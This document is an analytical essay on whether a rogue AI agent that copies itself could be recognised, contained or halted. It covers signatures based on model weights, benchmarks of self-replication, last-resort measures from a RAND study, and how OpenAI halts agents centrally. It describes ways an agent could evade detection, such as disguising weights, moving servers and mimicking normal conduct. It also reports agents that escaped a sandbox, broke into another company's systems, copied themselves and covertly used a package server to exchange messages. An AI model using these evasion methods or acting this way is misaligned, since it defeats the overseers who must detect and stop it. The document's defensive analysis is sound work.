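One can argue from three premises that nobody could contain such an agent:

1. To contain a loose agent, defenders must recognise it by some feature.
2. The agent can change any feature they use.
3. It can do so without losing the abilities it needs.

The first premise is too strong, because a patch keeps out any program that relies on the patched flaw, and a list of approved programs blocks an unknown agent whatever it looks like. Recognition matters most for finding copies that are already running.

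The second premise is ambiguous. An agent might be able to change each feature eventually but not all of them before defenders act, and a single unchanged feature may be enough to link the new version to the old one. Suppose defenders track seven features and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of disguising each. If the chances are independent, it has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of disguising all seven, and a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so five times in a row. This calculation favours defenders, because it assumes that they can observe every feature and that each one points clearly to the agent.

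The third premise depends on the feature:

| Feature | How the agent could change it | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Rewrite it | Cheap, but a bad edit can disable the agent |
| Model parameters | Train the model further or switch to another | Computing power, and perhaps lost abilities or a different aim |
| Memory | Encrypt, reword or delete its notes | Deleting notes loses what the agent has learned |
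| Credentials | Steal, buy or register new ones | Takes time and may leave records |
| Computing demand | Use a smaller model or run it more slowly | Weaker or slower work |
| Network contacts | Move to new servers and addresses | Copies may lose touch with one another |
| Conduct | Pursue the aim by other means | The alternatives may work less well |

**Harness code** is the easiest part to change. The main danger for the agent is breaking the code it uses to make edits, because it then can't repair itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, a poor change made later improvements harder. A loose agent could keep old versions as backups, but a defender who seized them could write a signature for each one.

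**Model parameters** offer a better signature, because an agent can alter them slightly without hiding where they came from. Hebbar and colleagues used a training method called LoRA, which adds a small correction to the original parameters. If W is a table of parameters with *d* rows and *d* columns, the new table is

W′ = W + BA

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *d* columns. Hebbar and colleagues used r = 32. If *d* were 4,096, A and B would together contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many as W.

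An agent that stored the correction separately would leave the original file intact, so its hash would still match. Adding the correction to W would change the hash, but a defender who had the original W could subtract it from the suspect copy's. Apart from rounding errors, every row of the difference would be a combination of the same 32 rows, which would be very unlikely if the two models were unrelated. The agent could reorder the model's internal units without affecting its output, much as Win32/Ghost reordered its subroutines, and the defender would then have to restore the order before subtracting.

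Whether a match is useful depends on who else has the model. If a company has never released its model, a copy on an outside machine is strong evidence of theft. A copy of a popular open-weight model is weak evidence of theft, because many people run it legitimately.

The agent could switch to a different model. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result suggests that a harness can keep working after such a switch, and even work better. But if the agent's aim came from its model's training rather than from written instructions, the new model might not have that aim.

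**Memory, credentials and network contacts** are easy to change on one machine but harder across many. If a copy moves to a new server, the others need a way to find it. Storm's machines used keys calculated from the date, which let researchers find and disrupt them. AI agents have left similar traces. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart used files on an internal package server as a message board.

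The agent's need for computing power is its hardest feature to remove. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The agent can run its model on captured machines, as the Toronto worm's design allows. It can also send its questions to a commercial provider, but the provider can cut it off.

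Many harmless programs use as much computing power, so heavy use alone can't identify the agent. Polygraph's signatures combine words that appear in every web request, since none of those words can identify malware alone, and features of a machine could be combined in the same way. Suppose 1 per cent of harmless machines run a large model, 1 per cent receive unexplained logins and 1 per cent exchange data with many unfamiliar machines. If these features were independent, only one harmless machine in a million would have all three. In practice, a shared research computer might well have all three, so the actual false-positive rate would be much higher.

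Preserving only an aim gives an agent the most freedom in its **conduct**. It can choose actions that look normal, as in Wagner and Soto's mimicry attack, without having to disguise a fixed sequence. But an agent that wants more machines still has to rent them or break into them, and repeated failures, like those of the worm that Guan and colleagues built, can reveal it.

None of these research systems tried to hide or to change all seven features at once. The evidence supports the second and third premises for harness code and partly supports them for the model, but there is little evidence about the combination.

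### Whether agents can copy themselves and survive

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as setting up a complete working copy, including the model, the agent's code and the software it needs, on other machines without human supervision. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills this requires, such as obtaining computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes improvement in several of these skills, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

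According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers.

An agent can score well on separate tasks and still have a low chance of completing all of them. If replication takes five steps and each works 60 per cent of the time, a single attempt at all five succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. With three tries at each step, the chance rises to 72 per cent. A loose agent's chances therefore depend heavily on whether its failures alert someone or use up its only opportunity.

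The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* compares two 2025 studies of autonomous replication. It treats RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, as weak evidence against autonomous replication, and a study by Pan and colleagues, which tested fewer but more complete scenarios, as weak evidence for it. Neither study showed an agent replicating over a long period while finding resources and avoiding detection.

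*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, using a different vulnerability each time. The Toronto worm followed in June. These results make self-copying look like much less of an obstacle than it did in 2025. Surviving a determined effort to remove every copy is a separate ability, which the Toronto experiment did not test.

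There is less evidence that an agent would try to replicate without being told to. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cited a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what it had been led to believe were its own code and parameters. AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant because nobody had told the agents to target that company, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains. But they were doing a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and breaking into another company's systems isn't the same as replicating there.

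### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could carry out alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had spread around the world.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The effect is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding can weaken the pulse tenfold. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. The pulse would also damage the power and communications systems that people need to fight the AI.

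Shutting down the Internet would do less physical damage, but it would be hard. The largest network providers could withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, has 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States. Switching these servers off would take about a day to stop most look-ups, because other servers keep copies of the records, and an AI could still use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. At best, any of these measures would stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, but existing copies would keep running.

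The pulse and the shutdown avoid the first premise because they don't require anyone to recognise the AI, so it can't escape them by changing its appearance. But they are enormously disruptive, because they affect everyone else's machines too.

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI tools. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. They would exploit its need for computing power, which is the hardest feature for an agent to change, but they would also slow down every legitimate program on those machines. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and remove it, so it would have to solve the recognition problem. It might also need so much independence that people could lose control of it. Its main advantage is that defenders could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have only the machines it could capture.

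Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative, and concludes that prevention and advance planning matter most. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting the power to a data centre, but calls them probably critical parts of an overall strategy. The study therefore shows that the global last resorts are bad options, but it doesn't show that a loose agent is unstoppable. Defenders could try the local measures first against something as slow as the Toronto worm.

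Even choosing a response requires some identification. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. They needed to know who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. Responsibility would presumably be harder to establish if an agent had changed its harness and servers.

### Halting an agent at its developer

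An agent that runs on its developer's machines is much easier to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt them.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how a halt works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The halt takes up to 35 seconds because the software caches earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default.

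The identification number comes from OpenAI's infrastructure, so even if an agent rewrote its harness, deleted its memory and changed its conduct, it would still have to request output from the model under that number. The halt also doesn't depend on an off switch in the agent's code.

A fast kill switch helps only if a person or program decides to use it. On 20 September, a research agent used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the job continued for hours. Most of the delay came after detection, so better monitoring alone would not have removed it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, connects the delay with efforts by US lawmakers to require AI kill switches. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security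 incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system now pauses the work automatically when a research model reaches the Internet.

A large group of agents can still write a lot in the 35 seconds before a halt takes full effect. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem. If each produced 50 tokens a second, they could write 17.5 million tokens in that time.

Central halting can also stop an agent that has broken into another company's systems, as long as its model still runs at OpenAI. It can't undo what the agent has done there. If the agent copies the model to outside hardware, the copy no longer sends requests that Control Room can refuse. Developers therefore need to prevent their models' parameters from being copied and make halting faster. Neither measure applies to an open-weight model like Qwen3.6-27B.
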